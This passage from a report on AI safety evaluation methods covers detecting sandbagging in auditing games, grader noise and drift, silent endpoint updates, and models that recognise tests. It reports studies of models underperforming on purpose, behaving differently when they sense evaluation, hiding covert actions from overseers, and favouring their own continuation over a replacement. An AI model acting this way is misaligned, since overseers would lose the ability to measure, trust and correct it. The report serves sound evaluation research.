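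Yew shows how easily expectations can create a false positive. The blue team was using a small model that it already knew to be harmless for comparison, and Yew was a copy of that model with extra layers that only made it look larger. The team expected a model of Yew's apparent size to perform better, so it took the weaker performance as a sign of sandbagging.

### Restoring an ability without detecting sandbagging

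In the second phase, the blue team trained models on a single correct demonstration from a test and measured how much their scores rose. Cedar's scores rose above those the red team had recorded with the model's ability unlocked, and the blue team identified it as sandbagging. The blue team ran out of time before trying this on the one test where Oak was sandbagging. When Taylor and colleagues did so after the game, Oak's score rose by about 35 points.

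Some honest models improved too. Baobab gained 10 points on a set of science questions, and the blue team's comparison model gained 10 on a reasoning test. On noughts and crosses, most models reached nearly 100%, because the opponent always played the same way and a model could win by copying the demonstration.

The size of a gain is therefore a poor measure of what a model was hiding. By the red team's measurement, Oak had hidden only 13 points, about a third of what it gained from training. An evaluator who flags every model that gains at least 10 points will also flag honest models like Baobab. A higher threshold would avoid this, but it could miss a sandbagger whose gain is no larger than an honest model's.

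The overlap doesn't matter to an evaluator who only wants to know what a model can do, because training restored the hidden ability in every case. According to the AI Security Institute's summary of the game, *Auditing games for sandbagging detection*, detection is still important because a model that sandbags may also be deceptive in other ways. Training may also be impossible for outside testers without the necessary access, or for open-ended tasks with no perfect answer to demonstrate.

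Taylor and colleagues say they can't estimate detection rates from ten models and one blue team. Five of the ten models came from an easier trial game, in which the blue team caught one of two sandbaggers and accused none of the decoys. In the final game, it again caught one of two sandbaggers in each phase. With one success in two attempts, the 95% confidence interval for the detection rate is 1% to 99%.

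The rare-event bound gives the number of models that a convincing test would need. A method would have to catch 29 out of 29 sandbaggers to show with 95% confidence that its detection rate is at least 90%, and clear 59 out of 59 honest models to show with the same confidence that its false-positive rate is below 5%. A blinded team can't repeat the game on the same models because it already knows the answers. An automated agent can, but repeated runs don't replace testing it on more models.

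### When most flags are wrong

A method with known and reasonably low error rates can still be wrong about most of the models it flags when the problem is rare. Suppose 2% of 1,000 models are sandbagging, and a method detects 80% of sandbaggers and wrongly flags 5% of honest models. On average, it would flag 16 sandbaggers and 49 honest models, so about 75% of the flagged models would be honest.

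| | Flagged | Cleared | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sandbagging | 16 | 4 | 20 |
| Honest | 49 | 931 | 980 |
| Total | 65 | 935 | 1,000 |

Only 16 of the 65 flags are correct, or about a quarter. If π is the share of models that are sandbagging, *d* the detection rate and *f* the false-positive rate, the share of correct flags is

$$\frac{d\pi}{d\pi + f(1-\pi)}$$

In the auditing game, 40% of the models were sandbagging, and at that prevalence 91% of the same method's flags would be correct. In AuditBench the prevalence is 100%, so the agent is always right when it says a model has a hidden behaviour. Neither figure helps much in judging how far to trust a flag in practice, where sandbagging may be much rarer and nobody knows the prevalence.

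When a fault is rare, lowering the false-positive rate makes flags more reliable than raising the detection rate does. In the example, a perfect detection rate would make only 29% of flags correct, while a false-positive rate of 1% would make 62% correct. Clean results are correct more often than flags, since only 4 of the 935 cleared models are sandbagging, but this is partly because only 2% of all the models tested are sandbagging.

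An evaluator could apply a second method to the 65 flagged models. If it had the same error rates and made its mistakes independently, it would flag about 13 of the 16 sandbaggers and 2 or 3 of the 49 honest models, so 84% of the models flagged by both methods would be sandbaggers. Independence is doubtful, though, because both the automatic transcript analysis and the deception probes gave grounds to suspect Baobab, a harmless model. If the second method wrongly flagged half of the 49 honest models, only about a third of the models flagged by both methods would be sandbaggers.

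The same problem arises with single answers, where the rates can be even lower. Suppose 1 in 1,000 of a model's answers is harmful, and a grader detects 90% of harmful answers and wrongly flags 1% of safe ones. Out of 100,000 answers, it will flag 90 harmful and 999 safe ones, so only 8% of its flags will be correct and the measured harmful rate will be about 11 times the true rate. For half of the flags to be correct, the false-positive rate would have to fall to 0.09%. To show that the rate is that low, an evaluator would need about 3,300 safe answers with no false positives.

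## What goes wrong when the model or grader changes between readings?

Subtracting one reading from another cancels the model's true rate only if both methods measure the same model. Suppose an evaluator uses two unbiased methods to test a model through a company's interface. Method A measures a harmful rate of 12% on Monday. That night, an update raises the true rate to 14%, and method B measures 14% on Tuesday. The evaluator would wrongly attribute the 2-point difference to the methods, although both readings were correct.

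Drift is a change in the model, the grader or the serving platform between readings. Noise, by contrast, can make readings disagree even when nothing has changed. Taking more readings averages out noise, but it doesn't remove drift if all of A's readings come before all of B's.

Two readings may not be of the same thing for several reasons:

- **Silent updates.** Evaluators usually reach a commercial model through an endpoint, an address where a provider serves a model under a fixed name. Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, monitored 53 endpoints for 23 days and found lasting changes at eight. The public changelog of one provider, Together AI, confirmed that it had redirected requests for a 7-billion-weight Mistral model to an entirely different one with 14 billion. Names that include a version reduce the risk but don't remove it. *Log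 Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) notes that providers may still change their hardware and software, or modify a model in response to new jailbreaks.
- **Server load.** A busier server processes requests in larger batches, and the size of the batch can change a model's output even at temperature 0.
- **A different access route.** *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured* compared ChatGPT's chat window with the programming interface for the same model. With web search off, the chat window was 2.8 points less accurate on BBQ and 2.6 points less accurate on SafetyBench, a multiple-choice safety test. With search on, it was 3.8 points more accurate on SafetyBench.
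- **A replaced grader.** The company that provides the grader may retire it, or the evaluator may switch to a newer model.
- **A model still in training.** If A reads the model after 10,000 training steps and B reads it after 11,000, the gap includes whatever the model learned in between. Saving a checkpoint and running both methods on it solves this.
- **An agent with a memory.** If an agent keeps notes from A's tasks, B tests an agent with more experience. The evaluator has to restore the same saved memory before each reading.

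Some of the disagreement between the programming interface and the chat window is ordinary noise. On BBQ without search, answers from the two disagreed 13.0% of the time, but repeated answers also disagreed 8.9% of the time within the programming interface and 10.0% within the chat window. The researchers collected all their data within one week to limit drift.

### An audit of a language-model grader

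In *Clean Engineering, Unstable Measurement*, Zhu and Zhang (2026) planned to use a language model to judge whether partly finished arithmetic solutions were heading for the right answer. They first wrote down how stable the grader had to be, and ended the project when the grader didn't meet that standard.

In one test, Zhu and Zhang had the grader give the probability that each of four solutions to a problem was correct, then ranked the solutions by these probabilities. When they repeated the requests in the same session, the typical correlation between the old and new rankings was 0.400, below the required 0.90. The median change in the probabilities was only 0.007, but the rankings were unstable because the solutions were nearly tied. In about 84% of problems, all four solutions were right or all four were wrong, and the two closest probabilities in a group typically differed by less than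 one part in a billion.

In another test, the grader ranked ten solutions directly. Zhu and Zhang sent the same 100 requests twice, at least 24 hours apart. Only 78 rankings were identical, short of the required 99. The top choice was the same in 95 cases, and 98.6% of pairs of solutions kept their order. All the metadata they recorded, such as the model's name and the server's status codes, was the same on both days.

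The results of these two tests are based on 31 groups of solutions and 100 repeated requests. The project logged 52,988 request attempts, but most were not part of these tests.

### Noise within a day

Noise that was already present within a day explains most of the disagreement behind the 78% figure. To check whether the model had changed overnight, Zhu and Zhang sent the same 100 requests five times a day on two days. Two runs on the same day typically gave identical rankings for 80.5% of requests, compared with 80.0% for two runs on different days. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about −3 to +4 points, so overnight drift could explain only a small part of the disagreement.

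A repeat over five more days gave 81.5% and 81.0%. Results were less stable on one of those days, when same-day agreement was 78.0%, compared with 80.0% to 82.5% on the others. Nothing the researchers recorded beforehand distinguished that day.

Averaging should therefore help more than waiting. In Zhu and Zhang's simulations, combining five rankings into one raised the agreement between two such combined rankings to 98%. But averaging would not have made the test with four solutions pass. When they simulated up to 500 samples per measurement, the rankings still failed the 0.90 requirement in all 500 trials. Over a third of the groups contained exact ties, which averaging cannot put in order.

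The instability affected models from several companies. Median same-day agreement was 87.9% for DeepSeek, 85.0% for OpenAI, 77.5% for Qwen and 74.0% for Mistral, and different-day agreement was within half a percentage point of each figure. Some providers return a code that identifies the server's configuration. DeepSeek's code stayed the same throughout, yet about 12% of its rankings changed. OpenAI's code took 19 values in one day, and answers with the same code agreed no more often than answers with different codes.

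Zhu and Zhang also ran an open model on their own server, using software designed to give the same output whatever the batch size. With no other traffic, 1.28% of repeated rankings differed. With eight other streams of requests running, 10.75% did, 8.4 times as many. These figures exclude badly formatted rankings. The preregistered rule counted those as disagreements, which gives rates of 7.2% and 17.0%, or 2.4 times as many under load. Load increased the noise on this server under both rules, but the size of the increase depends on which rule is used. The result covers one model and one server setup, and Zhu and Zhang don't claim that load causes the instability on commercial endpoints.

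Load could also bias a comparison if it pushed scores in one direction. An evaluator who ran method A at night and method B during working hours would then find a difference in scores unrelated to the methods. The audit measured how often rankings changed but not whether they shifted consistently, so it does not rule this out.

### Planted errors of known size

A stable grader may still measure the seriousness of errors poorly. Zhu and Zhang tested this by planting arithmetic mistakes of known size. Each set had one correct solution and nine with mistakes, and the grader ranked all ten. The table shows how often it ranked the correct solution above a wrong one. Guessing would give 50%.

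| Size of the error, relative to the right answer | Correct solution ranked higher (%) |
|---|---|
| Under 0.1% | 76 |
| 0.1% to 1% | 79 |
| 1% to 10% | 81 |
| 10% to 100% | 99 |
| 100% or more | 90 |

The grader responded to the type of mistake rather than its size. Larger errors seem easier to spot, possibly because the mix of mistake types also differs between rows. When Zhu and Zhang compared mistakes of the same type, the grader did no better on larger ones in four of the five types. For the largest off-by-one errors, it ranked the correct solution higher only a third of the time, though this is based on just 36 comparisons.

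Changes in scores over time are harder to interpret when a grader scores equally serious types of mistakes differently. If a model update replaces one type with another, the scores may rise or fall even though the mistakes are just as serious.

Zhu and Zhang limit their claims to the setups they tested. They observed the ranking failure with one family of graders, one prompt template and artificial arithmetic problems in one language, and their choice of problems created the near-ties. They say a grader may be more stable when it compares clearly different answers.

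Zhu and Zhang's finding of little drift also covers only seven days of testing. Chauvin and colleagues found changes at eight of 53 endpoints in 23 days. At that rate, an endpoint would have about an 8% chance of changing during Zhu and Zhang's longer test, which spanned 12 days, so it is unsurprising that they saw no jump. An endpoint can be noisy every day and also change abruptly a few times a year.

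### The order of the readings

If drift is possible, the order of the readings matters. Suppose methods A and B are unbiased and noiseless, and each reads the model twice. The true harmful rate starts at 10% and rises by half a percentage point between readings, so the four readings are 10%, 10.5%, 11% and 11.5%. In the order A, A, B, B, the average is 10.25% for A and 11.25% for B, a false gap equal to two steps of drift. In the order A, B, B, A, both averages are 10.75%.

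This arrangement is called counterbalancing. It works here because A's and B's readings have the same average position in time, but it doesn't cancel every kind of drift. The table gives the false gap, B minus A, in points.

| Order | Steady drift (10, 10.5, 11, 11.5) | Accelerating drift (10, 10.5, 12, 14.5) | Sudden jump (10, 12, 12, 12) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, A, B, B | +1.0 | +3.0 | +1.0 |
| A, B, A, B | +0.5 | +1.5 | +1.0 |
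| A, B, B, A | 0 | −1.0 | +1.0 |

If drift accelerates, the order A, B, B, A leaves a gap in the opposite direction, because the last and highest reading is from A. Adding the mirror image, to give A, B, B, A, B, A, A, B, cancels both steady drift and drift that accelerates at a constant rate. A silent update would usually cause a sudden jump, which neither order reliably cancels.

Interleaving works better. The evaluator sends each test item through both methods in quick succession, instead of finishing one method before starting the other. If each method takes five hours to run 1,000 items and the true rate drifts upwards by 0.2 points an hour, running all of method A and then all of method B creates a false gap of 1 point. Alternating between them puts the two readings of each item 18 seconds apart, which reduces the false gap to 0.001 points. Choosing at random which method goes first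 on each item removes the remaining gap, on average, and also protects against regular cycles in server load.

If the provider updates the model halfway through an interleaved run, the comparison between methods is still fair, but it describes a mixture of two models. The evaluator should record the time of each request to be able to calculate the gap between methods separately before and after the change. Interleaving also assumes that one method's reading doesn't affect the next, which is false for an agent that remembers earlier readings.

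### Anchor items and control models

An evaluator can't interleave a reading from January with one from June, so they have to keep some part of the evaluation fixed to find out what changed between the two.

Anchor items are prompts or saved answers that the evaluator includes unchanged in every round. The evaluator can use saved answers to check whether the grader has changed. Suppose a model's measured rate of harmful answers was 12% in January and 16% in June on the same prompts. In June, the evaluator rescores the January answers with the current grader and gets 14.5%. The answers haven't changed, so 2.5 points of the rise come from the grader. The other 1.5 come from the model, its serving platform or noise. This check needs only the January answers and their original scores, so it works even if the January grader no longer exists.

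Anchor answers should cover the types of mistake that matter. Zhu and Zhang's planted errors suggest that a grader could change how it treats one type of mistake but not another, and anchors with only one type of mistake could fail to reveal this.

Some methods have parts that saved answers can't test, such as a second model that plays the user. To account for changes in these parts, the evaluator can store a control model's weights on their own machines, so that the model stays the same, and test it alongside the target in every round. If the control's rate rises from 20% to 23% while the target's rises from 12% to 16%, the simplest correction subtracts the control's 3-point rise from the target's 4-point rise, leaving a rise of 1 point.

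That correction assumes the method's drift affects both models' readings equally. By the formula for the expected reading, a 10-point rise in the grader's detection rate would add 2.0 points to the reading for a model whose true rate is 20%, but only 1.2 points for one whose true rate is 12%. The control should therefore have a harmful rate close to the target's, and preferably a similar writing style. The correction also adds noise. If each reading has an independent standard error of 1 point, the measured change in the target has a standard error of 1.4 points before the correction and 2.0 after it.

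### When the grader is replaced

If a score changes after a switch to a new grader, the new grader may be more accurate, or it may just make different mistakes. Yang, Hou and Yang (2026) call this evaluator-replacement ambiguity in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*. They compared graders on a fixed set of human-labeled answers. The graders were four sizes of Qwen3 and four successive releases of MiniMax M2. On three of the datasets, the graders had to pick the better of two answers.

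Eighteen McNemar tests each compared one grader with the next larger or newer one. After correction for multiple testing, only the step from the 1.7-billion-weight Qwen3 to the 4-billion-weight version gave a statistically significant improvement, and only on two datasets. On LLMBar, a set of deliberately tricky comparisons, accuracy rose from 46.3% to 61.7%. None of the nine tests between MiniMax releases was significant, and accuracy differed by at most 2.2 percentage points.

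Swapping one MiniMax release for another could still change a model's score. LLMBar has 419 examples. If one grader were right and the other wrong on 10% of them, only an accuracy gap of about 3 points or more would be significant, so the test could miss a 2-point change. Two graders with the same accuracy can also be wrong about different answers. A model that often writes the kind of answer they disagree about would get a different score after the change.

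Newer graders can also still be sensitive to the order of the answers. The latest MiniMax release changed 14.7% of its LLMBar verdicts when the two answers swapped places, the highest rate among the four releases. The smallest Qwen3 changed 32.0%. The most accurate grader also differed between datasets, so comparing graders on one dataset may not predict how replacing a grader would affect results on another. Yang and colleagues tested only two model families in this way, and their datasets measure general answer quality, not safety.

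Before retiring a grader, an evaluator should run it and its replacement on the same saved answers from the evaluation. The comparison gives the new grader's bias relative to the old one's for each model tested, so later readers can tell how much of a break in a series of scores came from the switch.

### Detecting silent changes

At temperature 0, a small change in a model's weights doesn't affect which word it picks for most prompts. Chauvin and colleagues therefore detect silent changes with the few prompts for which two words are practically tied. The model gives each word about half the time. A tiny change to the weights breaks the tie, and the model then gives the same word every time.

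The researchers collected 50 answers to each of about five such prompts per endpoint, and then three new answers a day. When a prompt has two equally likely answers, three answers in a row will all be the same a quarter of the time (2 × 0.5³ = 0.25), even if nothing has changed. The researchers therefore averaged over the prompts and counted a change only if it lasted at least four days. In tests on small open models with known changes, a model altered by a single step of fine-tuning looked more changed than an unaltered one 87% of the time. Hourly monitoring would cost an average of $0.52 a year per endpoint.

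In a wider survey, Chauvin and colleagues found prompts suitable for this method on only 78% of 131 endpoints, and the prompts seldom work on another model. *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (2026) instead uses one fixed set of ordinary prompts for every endpoint, and the same prompts can still be used after a change. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* compares the probabilities that the model assigns to words. This comparison can also detect a single step of fine-tuning, but only 23% of the reachable endpoints on OpenRouter, a service that connects users to many providers, return the probabilities.

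These methods show that something has changed, but not whether the change affects safety. A check based on item response theory comes closer to that question. For a model with ability θ, the theory gives the probability of a safe answer to an item as

$$P = \frac{1}{1+e^{-a(\theta-b)}}$$

where *b* is the item's difficulty and *a* is its discrimination, meaning how sharply it separates models just above that difficulty from those just below. Once an evaluator has estimated *a* and *b* from many models, a short test is enough to estimate θ for one model and compare it with an earlier value. If a model has an even chance of passing each of 40 items and every item has a discrimination of 1.5, the standard error of θ is about 0.21. Two estimates would then have to differ by about 0.6 to show that something had changed.

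Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found that a 40-item test could distinguish 99.5% of the 8,911 pairs among 134 models on at least one benchmark. But most of those pairs are unrelated models, and a silent update usually replaces a model with a closely related one. Of the 41 pairs that the test couldn't distinguish, 24 paired different versions or sizes of a model from the same company.

Comparing individual answers works better for such pairs because two models with the same ability can pass different items. The 41 pairs disagreed on a median of 1,052 of about 5,000 items. The researchers collected new answers to 500 items from 16 endpoints and matched them to earlier records. They correctly identified 13 of 14 distinct models and did not distinguish between two endpoints that seemed to serve the same weights.

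A blog summary by Fonseca Rivera and colleagues gives a detection rate of 94% to 97% for changes behind an endpoint. In the paper, that figure applies only to models instructed to sandbag.

If an endpoint's new answers match its old ones, this shows that it still behaves as it did, though its weights may have changed. A mismatch is meaningful only if it exceeds the endpoint's normal variation between runs, which the researchers estimated by running it repeatedly. A change in the grader can also make an unchanged model appear to have a different ability. Rescoring the old answers with the current grader guards against this.

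### What open weights solve

When a developer publishes a model's weights, an evaluator can download them and record a hash. This is a short code calculated from the file, and it would almost certainly change if any weight changed. Nobody can then update the model silently, and another laboratory can test the same checkpoint years later. The same applies to a grader with open weights. But a frozen grader can become less accurate, because newer models may write answers that it grades badly.

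Downloading an open model matters because the version on someone else's server can change. Together AI, for example, replaced the open-weight Mistral model it was serving. Even on the evaluator's own server, the same weights can produce different outputs, as Zhu and Zhang's test under load showed. The evaluator therefore also has to record the hardware and software, keep the load similar for both methods, and repeat some readings to measure the remaining noise. If an agent searches the live web, its results can drift even when the weights stay the same.

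If the model under test is closed, evaluators can't keep it fixed by using open weights. An outside evaluator can interleave the methods and monitor the endpoint for changes, but only the developer can provide a checkpoint that is certain to stay the same.

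## What goes wrong when the evaluation changes the model?

An evaluator who holds a model's weights can rule out silent updates, but the model may still behave differently in a test than in ordinary use. For example, it might recognise the test and refuse more often. This difference is distinct from drift, because the weights stay the same, and from noise, because averaging more runs doesn't remove it.

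The measurement equation needs another term for this. Let *r* be the induced behaviour, meaning the amount by which a method changes what the model does. Let *b* now cover only mistakes in reading what the model did, such as a grader's errors. If *T* is the harmful rate in ordinary use, then

$$A = T + b_A + r_A + u + e_A$$

and the difference between two methods on one checkpoint becomes

$$A - B = (b_A - b_B) + (r_A - r_B) + (e_A - e_B)$$

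Repeating both methods shrinks only the last bracket. Suppose a checkpoint's harmful rate in ordinary use is 12%. Method A reads it correctly, and method B reads 8%. At least two explanations fit:

| Explanation | Harmful answers during B (%) | B's reading (%) | Expert's count on B's answers (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model is more cautious under B | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| B's grader misses a third of harmful answers | 12 | 8 | 12 |

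More runs of A and B would give the same 4-point gap in both cases. An expert who labels B's saved answers can tell the two cases apart, as the last column shows. But if the evaluator had only method B, an expert check would find nothing wrong in the first case, because B's grader is right about every answer there. Correcting a grader with expert labels removes *b* but does not remove *r*.

Induced behaviour can also distort a comparison between two versions of a model. A constant reading error cancels when one method reads both versions, but *r* may change from one version to the next. If a model recognises a share *w* of the prompts as a test, and its harmful rate on those prompts is *p*<sub>1</sub> instead of the usual *p*<sub>0</sub>, then

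$$r = w\,(p_1 - p_0)$$

Suppose both versions have a harmful rate of 12% normally and 2% when they recognise a test. If the old version recognises 30% of the test prompts as tests and the new one 60%, *r* goes from −3 to −6 percentage points, and the reading falls from 9% to 6%. The new version looks safer, although users would see no difference.

Recognizing a test can also make a model look less safe. Abdelnabi and Salem point out in *Do LLMs Comply Differently During Tests?* that a reasoning model may comply more readily with a harmful request if nothing real seems to be at stake. In that case *r* is positive, and the test overstates the harmful rate.

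### How often does a model recognise a test?

Evaluators usually measure evaluation awareness by having a language model search the tested model's written reasoning for remarks such as "This appears to be a test". The rate of such remarks can fall while recognition rises. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple et al., 2026) cites results from the UK's AI Security Institute on two versions of Claude. When the institute asked the models after each interaction, Opus 4.5 identified 12.5% of the evaluations and Opus 4.6 identified 45.5%, but the rate of unprompted remarks about being evaluated fell from 11.0% to 2.3%. However, asking afterwards may prompt recognition that did not occur during the task.

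Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, searched the internal activity of six open models for signs that the models recognised when they were being tested. They used 16 pairs of prompts, with one prompt in each pair describing the model's conversation partner as a real user and the other as an AI evaluator. They took the average difference in activity between the two as a direction, and scored other prompts by their position along it. At each model's best layer, a random test prompt had a more test-like score than a random ordinary prompt over 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Yet at least 93.9% of each model's outputs on an honesty test contained no sign of awareness of being tested.

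The 70% is weaker evidence of recognition than it looks. The test prompts came from the honesty benchmark and the ordinary ones from real users' conversations, so they also differ in subject and style. Choosing the best of many layers also inflates the result. The internal score for a prompt hardly predicted whether the model would remark on being tested. The correlation stayed below 0.19 at every layer, and for four of the six models it was no better than that from a random direction.

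To get a more reliable label for when a model recognises an evaluation, Donnelly and colleagues trained a copy of the model Qwen3.5-27B to print the sign § in its answer whenever it recognised one, without mentioning this in its reasoning. They then tested whether detectors could predict the sign from internal activity before it appeared. The detectors were ten probes, 22 versions of a technique that translates internal activity into words, and copies of the model that could answer questions about that activity. None predicted the sign reliably. The detectors came from the original model, so the retraining may have put them at a disadvantage. Donnelly and colleagues otherwise consider this an easy case, because the copy relied on conspicuous cues.

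So *w* is unknown for most models. Recognition may be common even in a model that rarely remarks on being tested. Frequent remarks do show that recognition is common, and this can be enough to make a result unusable. Heidari and colleagues cite a case from Anthropic's documentation in which an outside evaluator declined to give an assessment of a new model's alignment because the model so often remarked on being tested.

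Recognition can also rise during training, which matters when comparing checkpoints from one training run. The developers of Olmo 3, an open model, publish a checkpoint from each stage. In the 32-billion-weight version, Heidari and colleagues found signs of awareness in 0.9% of outputs from the base model, 3.4% after training on example answers, 3.8% after training on preferences and 6.1% after the final reasoning stage. Feng, Minegishi and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal Through Neuron-Level Intervention*, found a similar pattern on two tests of refusal, with about the same rate after the two middle stages and a substantially higher rate after reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. The 7-billion-weight version showed no clear rise after the first of these stages in Heidari and colleagues' data, so the pattern may not be general.

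### Changing recognition while the weights stay fixed

To estimate *r*, an evaluator can keep the checkpoint, prompts and grader the same and change only whether the model recognises the test.

A simple way to check whether being evaluated changes a model's behavior is to tell the model that it is being evaluated. Migliarini, Pereira Pizzini and colleagues (2026) did this in *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models*, which tests whether models resist replacement. The model plays either the system in use or its proposed successor, and sees the same benchmark scores in both roles. The self-preservation rate is the share of scenarios in which the model recommends keeping the old system when it plays that system, but recommends the switch when it plays the successor. Adding the sentence "This is an evaluation" changed the rate from 33.2% to 19.7% for a reasoning version of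 Qwen3-30B, and from 76.6% to 78.7% for a version without extended reasoning. The reasoning model's 13.5-point drop is weaker evidence than it seems, because its rate has a standard deviation of 14.9 points between runs.

Another way is to stop the model partway through its reasoning, insert or delete a remark about being tested, and let it continue. Schoen and colleagues (2025), from Apollo Research and OpenAI, found that such edits changed how often models took covert actions, meaning actions they hid from their overseers. Knecht and colleagues (2026) found at most small effects on the answers of open reasoning models.

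Deleting a remark may not remove the recognition behind it. In *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal*, Zhuang and Aranguri (2026) cut Qwen3-32B's reasoning just before the remark and let the model continue. It made a remark of the same kind in 66% of the continuations, often in the next sentence. An evaluator who assumed that the edit had removed the recognition would underestimate the recognition's effect.

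Steering acts on the internal activity directly. The researcher finds a direction that separates test prompts from ordinary ones, as Heidari and colleagues did, and adds or subtracts it while the model answers. The weights don't change, and the researcher can switch the steering off again, so this is an experiment within one checkpoint. Let *k* be the share of the induced behaviour that steering removes, and *s* any effect that steering has on behaviour by other means. Subtracting the steered reading from the ordinary one leaves

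$$A_{\text{ordinary}} - A_{\text{steered}} = k\,r_A - s + \text{noise}$$

This equals *r* only if steering removes all of the induced behaviour and has no other effect. The grader must also score steered answers as accurately as ordinary ones, which it may not do if steering changes the model's style.

Steering has worked where the induced behaviour was known. In *Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models to Act Like They Are Deployed*, Hua and colleagues (2026) trained a model to add annotations to its computer code only during evaluations. Steering it to act as if it were in ordinary use reduced the annotations, even when the prompt contained a sign that it was a test. But a planted reaction may be easier to remove than a natural one, for the same reasons that planted faults may be easier to find.

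### No hidden self-preservation, or none that steering could reveal

Migliarini and colleagues used steering to find out whether models hide self-preservation when they recognise that they are being tested. If they do, suppressing that recognition should raise the self-preservation rate.

| Model | No steering (%) | Recognition suppressed (%) | Recognition encouraged (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 Nemotron 49B | 56.7 | 56.2 | 39.9 |
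| Qwen3-30B, reasoning version | 33.2 | 22.4 | 27.0 |

The rate didn't rise in either model, which is weak evidence against hidden self-preservation. Only about 1% of each model's outputs mentioned being tested, so there was little stated awareness to suppress. If Nemotron recognised the test only when it mentioned it, *w* was about 0.008 and *r* was at most a point or two. Qwen's rate fell in both directions, by less than its standard deviation between runs.

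Steering Nemotron towards recognising that it was being tested lowered the rate by 16.8 points, but remarks about being tested rose only from 0.8% to 5.2% of outputs. Each scenario has two answers, one per role, so the extra remarks could have affected at most about 9% of scenarios. The rest of the fall must have come from recognition that the keyword search missed or the model did not state, or from a direct effect of the steering. The experiment can't separate these causes.

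Migliarini and colleagues couldn't steer the two models whose outputs mentioned being tested more often. Such remarks appeared in 9.4% of outputs from Claude Haiku 4.5, which had a self-preservation rate of 12.7%, and in 4.1% of outputs from DeepSeek-R1, which had a rate of 51.1%. Without steering results for Haiku, its low rate may be its usual behaviour or a reaction to the test.

### Different beliefs about what is being tested

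Treating a model's recognition of testing as a single quantity can also mislead. Zhuang and Aranguri had Qwen3-32B respond 500 times to each of the 55 harmful requests that had drawn the most remarks about testing. Some remarks described a test of capability, such as whether the model could follow complicated instructions, while others described a test of safety, such as whether it would refuse.

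| Steering | Complied after a capability remark (%) | Complied after a safety remark (%) | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.3 | 25.2 | 32.1 |
| Towards recognition | 71.3 | 25.8 | 45.5 |
| Away from recognition | 59.6 | 36.1 | 23.6 |

The gap is large in every row, although the last one is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from 4 to 39 points. This correlation doesn't show that the remark leads to compliance, because a model that is already going to comply may describe the request as a test of following instructions as a result of that decision.

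Zhuang and Aranguri also inserted remarks of each kind into reasoning that had none, which could show whether the remarks cause a change in compliance. In the comparison they highlight, compliance differed by 21.9 points between a remark about following complex instructions and one about the model's ability to refuse. But in their results section they write that safety remarks raised compliance and capability remarks lowered it, while in their discussion they write the opposite. Until they resolve this contradiction, the experiment shows that the wording of a remark affects compliance, but not which wording increases it.

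The meaning of a suppression figure depends on which kinds of remark are suppressed. In the unsteered answers, the refusal rate was about 35% with no remark, 43% after a capability remark and 80% after a safety remark. Suppose a test in which 20% of the answers contain a capability remark and another 20% contain a safety remark. If the remarks caused the differences in refusal, removing all the capability remarks would lower the overall refusal rate by 1.6 points, and removing all the safety remarks would lower it by 9 points. Either change would halve the number of remarks, so an evaluator could describe either as halving the model's awareness of the test.

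Steering towards recognition changed the kind of recognition as well as the amount. Pure capability remarks rose from 29% to 57% of all aware answers, and pure safety remarks fell from 44% to 19%.

### Does steering change refusal directly?

The direct effect *s* is probably the biggest obstacle to interpreting a steering experiment. A direction that separates tests from ordinary use may overlap with one that controls refusal. Steering would then make the model refuse less even if recognising the test did not affect its refusals.

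Feng and colleagues measured this overlap in the reasoning model QwQ-32B. They compared each neuron's activity in sentences that mentioned a test with its activity in the rest of the same reasoning. They then took the neurons that differed most and froze each one at its average activity outside such sentences. In their main experiments, the rate of remarks about being tested ranged from 12.6% to 51.8% across models and benchmarks, and freezing 5,000 neurons cut it to at most 1.4%. Freezing the same number of randomly chosen neurons had little effect.

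Refusals also fell, but not mainly because the remarks were gone. Feng and colleagues looked at questions on which QwQ-32B made no such remark with or without the intervention. Freezing 30,000 neurons lowered the refusal rate on these questions from 56.5% to 46.4%, while freezing the same number of randomly chosen neurons lowered it to 54.5%. In another test, freezing only 1,000 neurons greatly reduced the remarks but left refusals close to their normal level.

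To separate the causes, they repeated the intervention while preserving whatever the neurons contributed along the model's refusal direction. This restored about half of the lost refusals, and the remarks stayed suppressed. They divided the fall in refusals as follows:

| Cause of the fall in refusals | Share of the fall (%) |
|---|---|
| Missing remarks about being tested | 4–10 |
| Weaker unstated recognition, or other internal changes | 39–47 |
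| Direct effect on refusal | 48–57 |

The confidence interval for the first share includes zero, and the first two shares are upper limits on the effects of stated and unstated recognition. So if suppression lowers QwQ-32B's refusal rate by 10 points, recognition accounts for at most about 5 of them. An evaluator who attributed all 10 to recognition would overestimate its effect by a factor of two or more.

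These shares come from one model and one set of 440 questions, and a different way of extracting the refusal direction could change them. There is also little evidence that unstated recognition weakened. Before the reasoning began, freezing 30,000 of the selected neurons lowered the score on a probe for recognition by 1.98, but freezing random neurons lowered it by 1.07.

Evaluators who use steering need comparisons that reveal *s*. The most obvious is to steer by the same amount in an unrelated direction. Zhuang and Aranguri report that Read and colleagues (2026) found unrelated directions can match dedicated ones at suppressing awareness. Evaluators can also check whether refusals of harmless requests change, since recognising a safety test gives the model less reason to alter its answer to a question about cooking. Heidari and colleagues got empty answers from Qwen3-32B at some steering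 strengths, and a grader that counted these as refusals would record a malfunction as safe behaviour.

### When developers train a model against the evaluation

Induced behaviour can also come from training before the test. If a developer keeps adjusting a model until it scores better on method A, the model may end up behaving well only in situations that resemble A. Suppose A and B both measure a harmful rate of 20% at first. After training aimed at A, they measure 8% and 18%. If neither grader changed, most of the 12-point improvement on A is specific to A. The relative bias between the methods has also grown from 0 to 10 points, so a paired comparison on the earlier checkpoint would not have predicted the bias on the later one. Migliarini and colleagues warn developers not to train against their benchmark, because doing so could lower the score and hide the behaviour without removing its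 cause.

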